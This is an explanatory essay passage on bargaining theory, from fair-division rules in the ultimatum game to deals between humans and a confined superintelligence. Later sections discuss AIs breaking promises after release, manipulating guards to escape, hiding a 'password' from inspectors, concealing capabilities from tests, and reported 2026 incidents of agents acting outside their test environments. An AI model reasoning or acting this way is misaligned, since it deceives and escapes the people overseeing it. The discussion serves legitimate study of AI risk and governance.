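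*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turned this idea into a mathematical procedure. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, and the players choose the best outcome that belongs to both sets. In one example, two players could get 1 each, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other should get 0.8. Each also wants the other to get 0.1 less for every unit that its own payoff falls below 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each, which is less than the 0.8 each was willing to let the other have.

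In the ultimatum game, whatever A doesn't keep goes to B, so B can't choose a bargain that is worse for both. But B can get the same effect on average by refusing unfair offers with a set probability. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that B accept the 13:11 bargain with 80 per cent probability. If both defect the rest of the time, A gets an average of 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, which is what it would get by accepting B's idea of fairness.

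Yudkowsky later used a version of this in *planecrash*, a long work of online fiction in which children learn how to divide 12 sweets. Let f be A's fair share and x the amount A proposes to keep. If x is more than f, B should accept with a probability p slightly below

f/x.

A then gets p × x on average, which is slightly less than the f it would get for certain by making a fair offer. So A can't gain by asking for more.

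If the fair division is 6:6, B accepts a 7:5 split a little less than 6/7 of the time, and an 8:4 split a little less than 6/8 of the time. If B accepted exactly 6/7 of the time, A would do equally well by offering 7:5 or 6:6. B should also make A's average payoff fall as its demand rises, as in this example:

| A's offer (A:B) | Limit on acceptance | Chance that B accepts | A's average | B's average | Average loss |
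|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:6 | – | 100% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 7:5 | 85.7% | 85% | 5.95 | 4.25 | 1.80 |
| 8:4 | 75.0% | 74% | 5.92 | 2.96 | 3.12 |
| 9:3 | 66.7% | 65% | 5.85 | 1.95 | 4.20 |
| 10:2 | 60.0% | 58% | 5.80 | 1.16 | 5.04 |
| 11:1 | 54.5% | 52% | 5.72 | 0.52 | 5.76 |

B refuses unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable for A, which is less often than people usually refuse them in experiments. B isn't trying to punish A, who may have made an honest mistake.

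A can use the same rule against a greedy B. If B will refuse anything below 8, A can offer 8 slightly less than 6/8 of the time and otherwise make an offer that B will refuse. B then gets slightly less than 6 on average. The rule is one answer to the symmetry problem, as long as both have similar ideas of what is fair. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that capable agents would reliably agree on what is fair.

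### The price of an honest disagreement

The children in *planecrash* sometimes have to solve a puzzle to earn the sweets, and one may have to work harder than the other. Suppose they earn 12 units, and A's effort is equivalent to losing 3 units and B's to losing 1. The surplus is then 8. For each to gain 4, A should get 7 and B should get 5. If B doesn't realise that A worked harder, B will think A's fair offer of 7:5 is unfair.

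If B accepts this 7:5 offer 85 per cent of the time, A receives 5.95 units on average and B receives 4.25, so together they lose 1.8 of the 12 units. They would lose all 12 if B refused every offer below 6. If B accepted every offer, they would lose nothing, but A could then offer 11:1 next time.

Almost all of this loss falls on B. Compared with an even split, A loses 0.05 units on average and B loses 1.75. If A wanted to wear B down, it could keep offering 7:5 while losing almost nothing, and B would have to put up with the loss or change its idea of what is fair.

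They may lose less if they can talk first. *Abadarian Trades* (Udell, 2022) recommends that both parties commit to the rule in advance. In the discussion of the essay, Tom Shlomi explains that they can then agree on a lottery that gives each party slightly less than the other thinks it deserves. In this case A should get just under 6 and B just under 5. They could come very close to this by choosing 7:5 with probability 1/2, 6:6 with probability 5/12, and no deal with probability 1/12, and would then lose about 1 unit instead of 1.8.

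Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each of two parties, A and B, exactly what the other thinks it deserves. A critic replied that A would then have no reason to be generous in judging what B deserves, because A's own payoff wouldn't depend on its answer. A small penalty for unfairness would give A a reason. The critic conceded that this seemed like "pure blackmail", but thought it acceptable because A could avoid the penalty without giving anything up.

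### Giving in to threats

In 2024, Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats. Let F be what A would get from the fair outcome, D what it gets if B gives in to its demand, and R what it gets if B refuses. B should give in with a probability below

(F − R)/(D − R).

This is f/x when A gets nothing from a refusal.

Samin's example is Chicken. If one driver swerves and the other drives on, the one who swerves gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100. A fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average of 2. If driver A instead commits to driving on, driver B should swerve slightly less than 102/105 of the time, or about 97 per cent. A then averages 1.85, less than the 2 from the coin toss. B averages about −4, which is much better than crashing every time but worse than always swerving.

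The rule does less for B when A's only aim is extortion. Suppose A threatens to spend 1 unit to destroy 3 units' worth of B's property unless B pays it 2. The fair outcome for A is 0, so B should pay less than a third of the time. If B pays 30 per cent of the time, A loses 0.1 on average and B loses 2.7, compared with the 3 B would lose by always refusing.

If A becomes capable enough to do the same damage for 0.1 units, B must pay less than 5 per cent of the time. If A can do it for nothing, B should never pay, since A would profit from even an occasional success. But A then loses nothing by making and carrying out the threat, so B's refusal gives A no reason to stop.

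Yudkowsky recommends never giving in to threats. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes him as writing that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. Nobody can gain by threatening a rock, because it doesn't respond, and a rational agent should be able to do at least as well as a rock. Samin agrees that B should refuse if it knows nothing about A's payoffs. If B does know them, he thinks it can safely reduce its losses by sometimes giving in.

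Both policies work mainly by discouraging A from making the threat. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a robber in a man's house who threatens to kill the man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational and begs the robber to go ahead. The robber can see that threats are now useless. A policy of ignoring threats is supposed to have the same effect without the drug, but a robber can't see a policy the way he can see the drug's effects.

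The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed a paper on functional decision theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he calls the theory's advice about blackmail insane. Supporters of the theory reply, as in the case of the computer virus, that a policy of refusing discourages people from making the threat, but they disagree about how widely to apply that policy. One of them said that nobody advises refusing to hand one's wallet to an armed mugger. A mugger usually knows little about the victim and expects most people to pay, so refusing is very risky and has little influence on whether the mugging happens.

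A can also resolve to make threats whatever B's policy is. A's targets may have an advantage here, because they would all benefit if everyone refused and so might cooperate in refusing. But A can disguise its threat as something B can't influence, for example by sending a representative who has no authority to change the terms, as a company might do with its customer service staff. B should treat the representative's demand as A's own, but should still get out of the way of a boulder that happens to roll down a hill, because no one sent it to make B move. B has to tell these cases apart to apply the policy, and a far more capable A may be able to make them look the same.

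### Is refusing an unfair offer a threat?

In 2026, a contributor to the online forum that hosts much of this discussion pointed out an apparent contradiction. People there commonly say that B should refuse unfair offers and that nobody should make or give in to threats. But suppose A plans to offer B 1 unit out of 10, and B says it will make sure both get nothing unless A offers at least 5. A only wanted more money and had no wish to hurt B, while B is proposing to hurt both of them to change what A does. B's demand therefore seems to be a threat that A should ignore.

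Refusing unfair offers with a set probability isn't a threat under the definitions used here, because a refusal leaves A no worse off than if the two had never met. But game theorists often use the word "threat" more broadly, and would say that B is making a non-credible threat.

Some people answered that it depends on what B demands. On this view, insisting on 9 units is a threat because it is more than B's fair share, but insisting on 5 is not. Others appealed to what society considers legitimate. It is acceptable to tell someone that you will call the police if they break into your house, but not that you will hit them unless they give you money. Another contributor accepted that both are threats and concluded that it is sometimes right to make a threat or give in to one.

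Each of these answers relies on a baseline for judging whether B has made A worse off. In the ultimatum game, the natural baseline is what A would have had without B, which is nothing. But suppose A is used to responders who accept 1 unit out of 12, and regards 11:1 as the normal result. A will then see B's policy as a threat to take away 11 units. By Samin's formula, A should give in to a demand for an even split less than 1/6 of the time, so that B gets less on average than the 1 unit A considers normal.

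The right baseline is harder to identify when the parties have a history. The contributor who raised the objection gave the example of someone who tells their partner, "if you don't do these dishes right now, I'll break up with you". Most people would call this a threat. If the baseline is never having met, leaving looks like a refusal, because the two wouldn't be together. But the partner may have moved to another city or turned down a job for the relationship, and could now be worse off than if they had never met. The partner would also lose a great deal compared with how they live now.

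Sometimes the baseline depends on facts that B can't check. A highwayman who says he will burn all of a merchant's silk unless he gets half is clearly making a threat. Suppose another highwayman warns of dangerous bands on the road ahead and offers to keep them away in return for some of the silk. He is selling a useful service if the bands would have attacked anyway, but making a threat if he sent them.

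In *planecrash*, the baseline depends partly on motive. A character wants to destroy the universe because he prefers that to Hell continuing to exist. He realises that the gods might fix Hell to stop him, but he doesn't let this affect his plans. If he did, he would be making a threat, and the gods would ignore it. On this view, B doesn't threaten A by doing what it would do even if it couldn't influence A. But a B that cares only about money would accept 1 unit if it couldn't influence A, so its refusal would count as a threat under this test.

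The line between refusal and threat therefore depends on the baseline. Samin's formula treats both cases the same way, so using it doesn't require drawing that line. It does require a value for F, so the dispute about what counts as a threat becomes a dispute about what A would fairly have had.

### A proposer who doubts that B means it

An A that knows B will follow the rule offers 6:6. But suppose A thinks there is a chance d that B will accept anything. If B's acceptance rates are those in the table, A's average payoff from offering 7:5 is

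5.95(1 − d) + 7d,

which is more than 6 if d is greater than 1/21, or about 5 per cent. If d is 10 per cent, A does best by offering 11:1, which brings it about 6.25.

B can allow for this doubt by refusing more often. If d is 10 per cent, B should accept 7:5 less than 84 per cent of the time and 11:1 less than 49 per cent of the time. But if d is 6/11 or more, A gains by offering 11:1 even if B would always refuse it when following the rule. The same calculation applies if A can't tell a responder apart from others who accept everything.

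In this respect, a more perceptive A is better for B, provided that B will follow the rule. But a perfect predictor might also foresee B's random choices and make an unfair offer only when B was going to accept it. If B uses the acceptance rates in the table and draws one random number to decide its answer to every possible offer, an A that can predict the number can ask for the most that B will accept. A would then get about 9.3 units on average and B about 2.7. B therefore needs a source of randomness that A can't predict.

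A also has to trust B to act on the result. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author, who ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, tried the rule on his employer. He told his boss he would certainly stay if he got the highest performance rating. He gave a 90 per cent chance of staying after an average rating, 70 per cent after a below-average one, and 50 per cent if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll. The author had offered a way to verify it, but the company thought this unnecessary.

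A far more capable A might be less trusting, because B has a reason to cheat. If B's die roll means it should refuse 5 units, B can still get the 5 by pretending that the roll meant it should accept. One commenter objected that A might announce that it had decided on a low offer before it knew whom it would face, so B would only lose by refusing. Samin thinks that B should follow the rule regardless of when A committed, because otherwise A would have a reason to commit early.

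### Changing B's idea of what is fair

A can't gain by demanding 7 units while B thinks that 6 is fair. But if A persuades B that 7 is fair, B will always accept a 7:5 split. A gains a full unit for each extra unit it convinces B is fair. So A can still benefit from being better at arguing, even though the rule removes its advantage from making the offer.

Even a bad argument can change what seems fair. In a dialogue about dividing six cows, one character asks for 15, then "compromises" on 5 and finally on 4. A bystander thinks she has been generous because she has given up so much. B can protect itself against this tactic by deciding what is fair before it hears A's opening claim, but then it may also ignore a good reason for A to get more, such as extra work that A did.

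The children in *planecrash* are supposed to refuse fewer offers over time as they develop a shared idea of fairness. This makes sense among people who are equally able to influence each other. But if B revises its standard of fairness whenever it has refused many offers, A can change that standard by being stubborn. Samin thinks B probably shouldn't adjust its standard when it deals with an alien mind, and certainly shouldn't adopt one that favours the other side.

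B might also consider asking for more than half. One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share on offer. This would be a mistake, because A would do best to offer two thirds, or 8 of the 12 units, and B would accept four ninths of the time, for an average of about 3.6 units. B would do better to demand 8 outright if A were certain to give in. Shlomi argues against this because an opponent who reasons like B would probably make the same demand. But a far more capable A may not reason like B, so B can't infer much about A's demands from its own.

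### Misstating what the deal is worth

B also needs to know how much A will keep. Suppose there are 18 units to divide, but A says there are 12 and offers B 6. B accepts because this seems fair, and A keeps the other 12.

In the discussion of Udell's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether A could exploit the rule by lying about its preferences. Shlomi replied that every bargaining method that leaves no gains unused has this weakness. He thought B could often estimate A's gain well enough, especially when money is at stake. Kokotajlo was more interested in cases where the parties can read each other's minds, which would leave little room for lies. But if A is far more capable, it may be able to read B's mind while B can't read A's.

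B can still partly protect itself by sometimes refusing offers that look fair. Suppose B thinks there are either 12 or 18 units, and only A knows which. If B accepts an offer of 6 slightly less than 3/4 of the time, an A with 18 units gets slightly less than 9 on average by pretending there are 12 and offering 6. It does better to offer 9, which B always accepts. But B also refuses about a quarter of the fair offers from an honest A with only 12 units. B then gets about 4.5 on average from this A instead of 6, so the policy is worthwhile only if the chance that there are 18 units is more than about a third.

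Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studied a related problem in which one player claims resources and the other sees the claim only imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both know each other's preferences, and it is more likely when the responder sees the claim less accurately. In repeated play, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the claimant knows what the responder saw, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder knows. B is often in this weaker position because A may not know how B has judged the offer.

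### More than one offer

The rule assumes that A makes a single, final offer. If A can try again after a refusal and B judges each offer separately, A should start with 11:1, then offer 10:2, and so on until B accepts. With the acceptance rates in the table, A would get about 10.2 units on average and B only about 1.8, even though B followed the rule for every offer.

B could decide that after refusing once, it will accept only a fair offer. A can exploit this too, by offering 11:1 first and 6:6 if B refuses. B accepts the first offer 52 per cent of the time, so A gets about 8.6 units on average and B gets 3.4.

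Samin suggests that B should refuse all of A's early offers, demand more than its fair share in reply, and apply the rule only once, when A makes its best offer. This requires B to recognise that offer, and A to believe that B won't consider another. If B is wrong about which offer is final, A can make a slightly better one.

A may also have a good reason to return. It might have tried its best alternative and found it worse than expected, or learned that B's goods are worth more than it thought. B would then lose a useful deal by refusing to reopen the talks, but it often can't tell whether A has learned something new or is pretending. Nobody in these discussions has found a rule that lets B accept honest second offers without also rewarding A for a low first offer.

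## Humans who hold the key to a confined superintelligence

In the ultimatum game, B gets its money as soon as it accepts an offer. Refusal is harder to use when B has to deliver first and A pays later, because B must decide before it knows whether A will pay. If A becomes far more powerful in the meantime, B also can't do anything about a broken promise.

Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, examines an extreme case. A is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and it wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. B is a group of people who have locked A in a box and hold the key. A can't make any paperclips unless it gets out, at which point it could turn everything within reach into them. B therefore seems to have something valuable to offer. In return for letting A out, B asks it to use half the universe for what humans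 want.

Soares argues against the hope that an AI following logical decision theory would leave humanity something because such agents can cooperate with each other in a single prisoner's dilemma. He uses a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the $1 million is there whatever the agent is going to do. An agent that follows logical decision theory then takes both boxes, since it gives up the $1,000 in the usual problem only because the million depends on its doing so. Similarly, A will give up half the universe only if B's decision to release it depended on whether A would.

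### Getting out without consent

The first obstacle is that A may not need the key. Soares writes that it "hacks through you like butter" because it could manipulate the people guarding it. Even if they could resist, the decision to release A might not be theirs. He expects some bureaucratic process to release it on the grounds that competitors are close behind. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the test environments meant to contain them, which suggests that even much weaker systems are hard to confine.

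Suppose there are 10 units to gain from A's release, and count what each party has now as 0. If A can never get out alone, the Nash solution is 5:5. If A has an 80 per cent chance of breaking out and taking everything, it can expect 8 units without B's consent, so an agreement adds only 2:

| A's chance of breaking out | What A expects without B | What agreement adds | Nash division (A:B) |
|---|---|---|---|
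| 0% | 0 | 10 | 5:5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 7.5:2.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 9:1 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.95:0.05 |

If the 8 units were instead an outside option, which only sets a minimum for A's share, B could get all of the remaining 2 units. B can't get more than 2 in either case, because A would then do better by breaking out.

The table assumes that B loses nothing it already had when A escapes. If A can take 8 units by escaping and B would lose 4 of its own as a result, the Nash solution leaves B with −1, because A's escape then works like a large threat in Nash's game.

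*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues that bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal. When the stronger party can hurt the weaker one, that payoff may be less than the weaker party had before they met. An agreement can therefore be peaceful, waste nothing and suit both parties better than fighting, and still leave people worse off than they were before AI.

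### Telling an AI that will pay from one that won't

Now suppose that A can't get out on its own and B really does decide whether to release it. B studies A's code, doesn't fully understand it, and puts the chance that A will hand over B's share at 50 per cent. Releasing A seems to be worth a quarter of the universe on average. That is more than B expects from the next AI, so B lets A out.

Long afterwards, A asks whether B would have acted differently if A had been going to cheat. B was only guessing whether A would cheat, and would have made the same guess about a cheat that looked the same. A therefore loses nothing by cheating, and gets twice as many paperclips.

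A short calculation shows how well B has to discriminate. Let s be the share that A has promised to pay, h the chance that B releases A if A would pay, and b the chance that B releases A if A would not. On average, a policy of paying gets A (1 − s)h and a policy of cheating gets it b. Paying is worthwhile only if

(1 − s)h > b.

For half the universe, h must be more than twice b. If B releases an honest A 60 per cent of the time, it must release a cheating one less than 30 per cent of the time. In the example, B releases both for certain, so A gets 0.5 by paying and 1 by cheating. B's estimate of 50 per cent was wrong because anyone who releases AIs on such an estimate gives them all a reason to cheat. (If A follows causal decision theory, it cheats whatever h and b are, because by then it is already out.)

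Both chances must refer to the same AI. Soares thinks that people who inspected many AIs would probably approve the well-meaning ones more often than the dangerous ones. But this gives a particular dangerous AI no reason to offer the humans anything in return if it would look equally dangerous either way.

An A that would keep its side of the deal has a reason to make its mind easy for B to read, but it has a stronger reason to look readable and cheat anyway. Soares imagines an A that hides a kind of password in a part of its mind that B can't follow. A would cooperate with another superintelligence, which would notice the password, but it cheats B because B doesn't notice. A therefore stays trustworthy to anyone who can check on it and exploits everyone else. Others might refuse to trade with an A that had cheated its creators, but Soares doubts that many would. To deter A, they would also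 have to offer it more than the half of the universe it gained by cheating.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a later essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares B to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so it seems worth buying if the chance that it works is above 80 per cent. But if the salesmen can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars, they will bring out the broken ones. More promises don't help the buyer, and neither does having no other way to get a car.

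Parties that can each see how the other makes decisions may be able to solve this problem. MIRI researchers designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Another of their programs, PrudentBot, also cooperates with programs that can check what it will do, but exploits some that can't.

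B's task is harder than FairBot's because B has to predict the superintelligence that A will become, which may be very different from the A it can inspect. A young AI might promise sincerely and be mistaken about what it will do later. According to *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, B shouldn't count on anything like honour either. People sometimes keep promises they no longer gain from, but the essay attributes this to how humans evolved. Even people often break their promises once the other side has become weak. European colonists broke some of their treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, though they mostly kept others.

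If B did understand A's mind well enough, it could probably build an AI that wanted what people want, so it would not need to bargain. Soares adds that such a B could ask for far more than half. It could keep A switched off unless A wrote verifiable code for a new AI that would spend 0.1 per cent of the universe on paperclips and the rest on human values. If A refused, B could store it and try a different AI.

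One commenter replied that the AIs could hold out too. Suppose a particular AI has a 1 in 100 chance of being the one that B creates. If it would accept 0.1 per cent of the universe, its expected share is 0.001 per cent. If every AI that B might create refuses less than half, and B gives in, that AI's expected share is 0.5 per cent. But B can also resolve never to give in, and then nobody gets anything. So even a B that can read minds perfectly faces the symmetry problem.

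### Rivals who ask for less

B can store one AI and try another only if it has time. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* describes a situation in which a reckless developer is two months from creating a second superintelligence, which would wipe out humanity and destroy A as well. Both A and B then have a strong reason to reach an agreement.

But the deadline weakens B's refusal. If B expects to die unless it releases A, it should release A even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that A will reward it. A can foresee this, and can later conclude that B would have released almost any AI, so B's decision didn't depend on whether A would reward it. In the condition above, the deadline raises b almost to h.

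A rival can also make A a better offer. A commenter on Soares's essay imagines that A wants paperclips and that the next developer's AI, C, wants staples. If B releases A in return for half the universe, A keeps the other half and C gets nothing. A can instead reject B's terms, stay in its box and let C take over, on the understanding that C will spend three quarters of the universe on paperclips. Each AI then gets a quarter of the universe more than it would have if A had accepted B's terms.

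B can't avoid being outbid by asking for less, because whatever share B wants, C can offer part of it to A and keep the rest. If B asks for 10 per cent, A keeps 90 per cent, and C can offer A 95 per cent and keep 5 per cent.

This deal requires A to know, from inside its box, that C will keep its side. Soares thinks two superintelligences may well be able to make such an agreement by predicting each other. If they can't, C has the same reason to cheat A that A had to cheat B.

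If B has no rival, B could benefit from competition between AIs. Another commenter pointed out that B could create one AI that wants paperclips, another that wants diamonds and a third that wants smiley faces, and let them outbid each other for release. The commenter suspected that the AIs would all work out the same minimum share to offer and refuse to go above it.

People can also undercut each other. In Mohseni's model, if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical human groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI needs what they offer. If three groups each have a key and the first asks for half the universe, the second can ask for a third, and the third for a tenth. They would have to act together to avoid this, and even then the benefit goes to those who have the keys. In one example Mohseni computed, a small group that controls something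 the AI depends on stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent. Well before that point, the rest of the population stays better off only if the AI cares a good deal about them.

### Describing the price

Even an honest A has to know what it has agreed to deliver. Soares first supposes that people want only diamonds. B explains that a diamond is a pattern of carbon atoms, each bound to four others, and A replies that this doesn't specify enough. If A has to guess the rest, it may produce something worth almost nothing to B. What people actually want is much harder to define than a diamond.

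Training A on examples of good and bad outcomes may not solve this. People will label some bad outcomes as good because they look good. A may then conclude that B was asking for whatever people would label as good, and fill half the universe with things that only look good.

A commenter objected that a superintelligence would know what people meant, probably better than they do. But A can know what B meant and still have committed to something else. If A keeps its side of the deal only because B's decision depended on whether it would, A has no reason to deliver more than B could check for. B therefore has to find the right idea in A's mind and confirm that A's commitment refers to it, which requires much the same ability as telling whether A will keep the deal at all.

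Soares warns that these are only some of the obstacles, and that people will probably fail earlier, by releasing a dangerous AI without asking for anything in return.

### Asking for much less than half

Another commenter agreed that A wouldn't give up half the universe, but thought it fairly likely that A would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. The commenter complained that Soares had set out to refute this modest hope but argued mostly about half the universe.

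B needs far less discernment to get a small share. The table shows the highest chance of releasing a cheat that still makes it worthwhile for A to pay:

| Share that B asks for | Limit on b if B releases every honest A | Limit on b if B releases 60% of honest As |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 10% | 90% | 54% |
| 1% | 99% | 59.4% |
| A millionth | 99.9999% | 59.99994% |

B has to do only slightly better than chance to get a millionth. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, the second box holds so little compared with the million that leaving it is worthwhile if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

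Soares replies that A can become extremely confident that B's decision didn't depend on A's intentions at all. Suppose that A looks back and puts the chance that B was really reading its intentions at e. If B was, it would have released A only if A was going to pay. If it wasn't, it would have released A anyway. Then h is 1 and b is 1 − e, and the condition becomes

e > s.

A should give B half the universe only if it thinks B was more likely than not to be reading its intentions. It should give B a millionth unless it is more than 99.9999 per cent sure that B wasn't. To become that sure from even odds, A would need roughly as much evidence as 20 coin tosses that all come up heads. For a trillionth, it would need the equivalent of about 40.

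A single star system is a far smaller share of the reachable universe. Soares says that A would need about 75 tosses' worth of evidence to refuse even that, or odds of about 1 in 4 × 10²². He thinks a superintelligence could gather that much evidence if it used a star's worth of resources to study how humans work. For example, it could use brain scans or observe that B had looked in entirely the wrong place.

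Soares and the commenter agree about half the universe but disagree about how sure A can be. Soares's answer becomes harder to defend as the share shrinks, because A must be more certain to justify keeping it. It is also hard to say what would justify putting the chance of being wrong about anything, including one's own reasoning, at 1 in 4 × 10²². Soares suggests that people balk at such odds because they are human. He still guesses that A would give people nothing, but he admits that he may have made a mistake and that A might give them a few kilograms of matter for running computations. The commenter thought Soares had almost conceded the point.

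The result also depends on what A wants. An A that wants as many paperclips as possible values the last star as much as the first. An A that mainly wants to protect itself gains little from another star, so it might give one up for a small chance that doing so is worthwhile.

A small share might come too late for many people. The commenter who thought A would give one up also thought A could first kill hundreds of millions of people, either in a conflict with humans or because it was racing against other AIs. A share of the universe that is tiny in the long run could also be most of what A controls at the start.

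### Buying mercy instead of withholding the key

Soares considers a plan in which B doesn't rely on the key. B promises that if A gives it half the universe, B will use part of that half to run copies of A and reward them for having been generous. A then can't be sure whether it is the original or a copy. But the reward has to come from what A gave B. If the reward is 1 per cent of the universe, A ends up with 51 per cent if it is generous and 100 per cent if it keeps everything.

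Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, gets around this by asking for less than he offers and drawing the reward from somewhere else. He proposes that, if humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, people should use it to simulate many societies like ours at the moment when an AI takes over. Any simulated AI that binds itself not to harm the humans on Earth would get ten real planets.

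When a real A takes over, it can't at first tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If p is the chance that it is, sparing Earth gains it an average of 10p planets and loses it an average of 1 − p. It should spare Earth if p is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A's side of the deal is also easier to describe, because A only has to leave people alive and free on one planet.

A must make a binding commitment before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi makes this a condition of the reward, so if A investigates first and turns out to be simulated, it does not get the ten planets.

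In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares objected that humanity might have almost no chance of succeeding. If success would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses, the few survivors couldn't provide even one star for everyone else. He also thought the survivors might prefer to keep their planets for other uses instead of giving them to AIs. Matolcsi believes the chance is far higher, and says he would give the AIs part of his own share.

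If Matolcsi is right, people could survive by offering A something in return for sparing them, even though they no longer have any power to refuse it. The proposal works only as an offer, because A could have a policy of ignoring threats, such as a promise to make the simulated AIs suffer for harming humans.

### Could humans and AIs reach a settlement?

Outside the thought experiment, people might deal with many AIs of different strengths, and each side could help or hurt the other. Some writers therefore expect a negotiated settlement even with AIs that don't share human goals.

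In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett thinks it more likely than not that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs with different goals to join society and campaign for legal rights. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argues that an AI without rights has a reason to hide its goals because it is at the mercy of whoever controls it. If the law protected it, it might state its goals openly and negotiate. This would help with the second obstacle, though an AI that planned to break its agreements later would still have a reason to look cooperative now.

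Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by permanently disabling or destroying the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides could make many small trades. Small trades would avoid the worst feature of the bargain over the box, which is that B hands over everything at once. If A cheats in a small trade, B loses little and can refuse the next one.

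Suppose each trade is worth 1 unit to A, and A could gain 3 by cheating once, after which nobody would trade with it. A should stay honest as long as it expects more than three further trades. But if A grows strong enough to seize 1,000 units by cheating, it must expect more than 1,000 further trades to have reason to stay honest. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni).

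In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the standard bargaining model of war, in which fighting wastes resources that the two sides could have divided. If a war over 10 units would destroy 2 units, and humans and AIs were equally likely to win, both would do better with any agreement that gave each side between 4 and 6. If the AIs had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 0.1 units, they could expect about 9.8 units from fighting, so humans could hope for at most 0.2 from an agreement.

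In the second case, peace is still better than war for both sides, but the AIs gain very little by agreeing to it. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein therefore limits his analysis to AIs about as powerful as humans, and says that such models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. A commenter on a discussion page for the paper replied that working out how to negotiate with humans seems to be a small part of the ants' problem.

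Even between equals, a settlement may not last, because AIs are likely to become more powerful. Humans may then expect the AIs to demand better terms later, and prefer to fight while they can still win. Goldstein notes that some agreements would themselves shift power to the AIs. Humans who let an AI improve itself, or give up the ability to switch it off, strengthen it in any later dispute. Handing over the key to the box is the extreme example, because B gives up all its power to refuse in return for a promise.

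Mohseni gives a condition for when people can bargain with an AI that doesn't care about them and stay as well off as they were before AI. Their leverage comes from what the AI would lose by doing without them and what they could make it lose by fighting. Each of these losses is measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all resources and full human cooperation. Together, they must exceed the share of resources that people need to live as well as before.

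Suppose an AI could produce 90 per cent as much without humans as with them, and humans could reduce its output by another 5 percentage points by resisting. Humans then have leverage worth 15 per cent of the total. If AI has made the resources humans use ten times as productive, people need a tenth of the total to live as they did before, so a good enough agreement may exist. If those resources are only five times as productive, people need a fifth, and the AI would do better with no agreement than by giving them that much.

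In this model, the first kind of leverage depends on whether the AI can do without humans. Making the AI more capable doesn't by itself reduce this leverage, because it increases what the AI can produce with and without humans in the same proportion. The second kind shrinks if the damage people can do grows more slowly than the AI's output. When both are gone, people can keep their former standard of living only if the AI cares about them or leaves them alone.

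Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI didn't want anything they had, but argues that an AI with open-ended goals could use their land, energy and materials, and might outbid people for these rather than attack them. Mohseni also argues against relying on law, because rights to trade and own property restrain an AI only while it would lose more by breaking the law than by obeying it. If the police are also AIs, people's protection depends on whether those AIs care about them.

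These replies assume that AIs will need humans less as they become more capable. Mohseni acknowledges that the model doesn't prove this, and that new kinds of work for humans might keep appearing. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether any AI will become able to do without human consent. If Barnett is right that none will, people keep some bargaining power. Otherwise, an earlier agreement protects them only if it still binds the AI once it no longer needs their consent.

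People might also refuse to let AI develop that far. Suppose today's arrangement gives humans and AIs 4 units each. With more capable AIs there would be 100 units to divide, but humans would be too weak to get more than 2. Humans would then do better to stop development, although both sides would gain from continuing if the AIs could guarantee humans 10. As with the strong states whose assurances nobody believed, the stronger party loses out because it can't commit to how it will act later.

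To use this veto well, people have to know how capable an AI already is, but in Mohseni's model the AI has a reason to hide its capabilities. If continuing is worth 10 units to the AI, and tests would expose half of all attempts to hide, the AI gains by hiding as long as the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 5 units. An AI that cares about people may also hide its capabilities if it values continuing, so concealment doesn't prove bad intentions.

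Mohseni recommends that people build ways to bind AIs to future terms while they can still stop the transition, because the AIs will have more bargaining power later. Any such safeguard has to keep working on an AI that may eventually outthink its designers. The AI could offer to help design it, but *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* points out that an AI clever enough to build a reliable safeguard is also clever enough to build one it can get around later.
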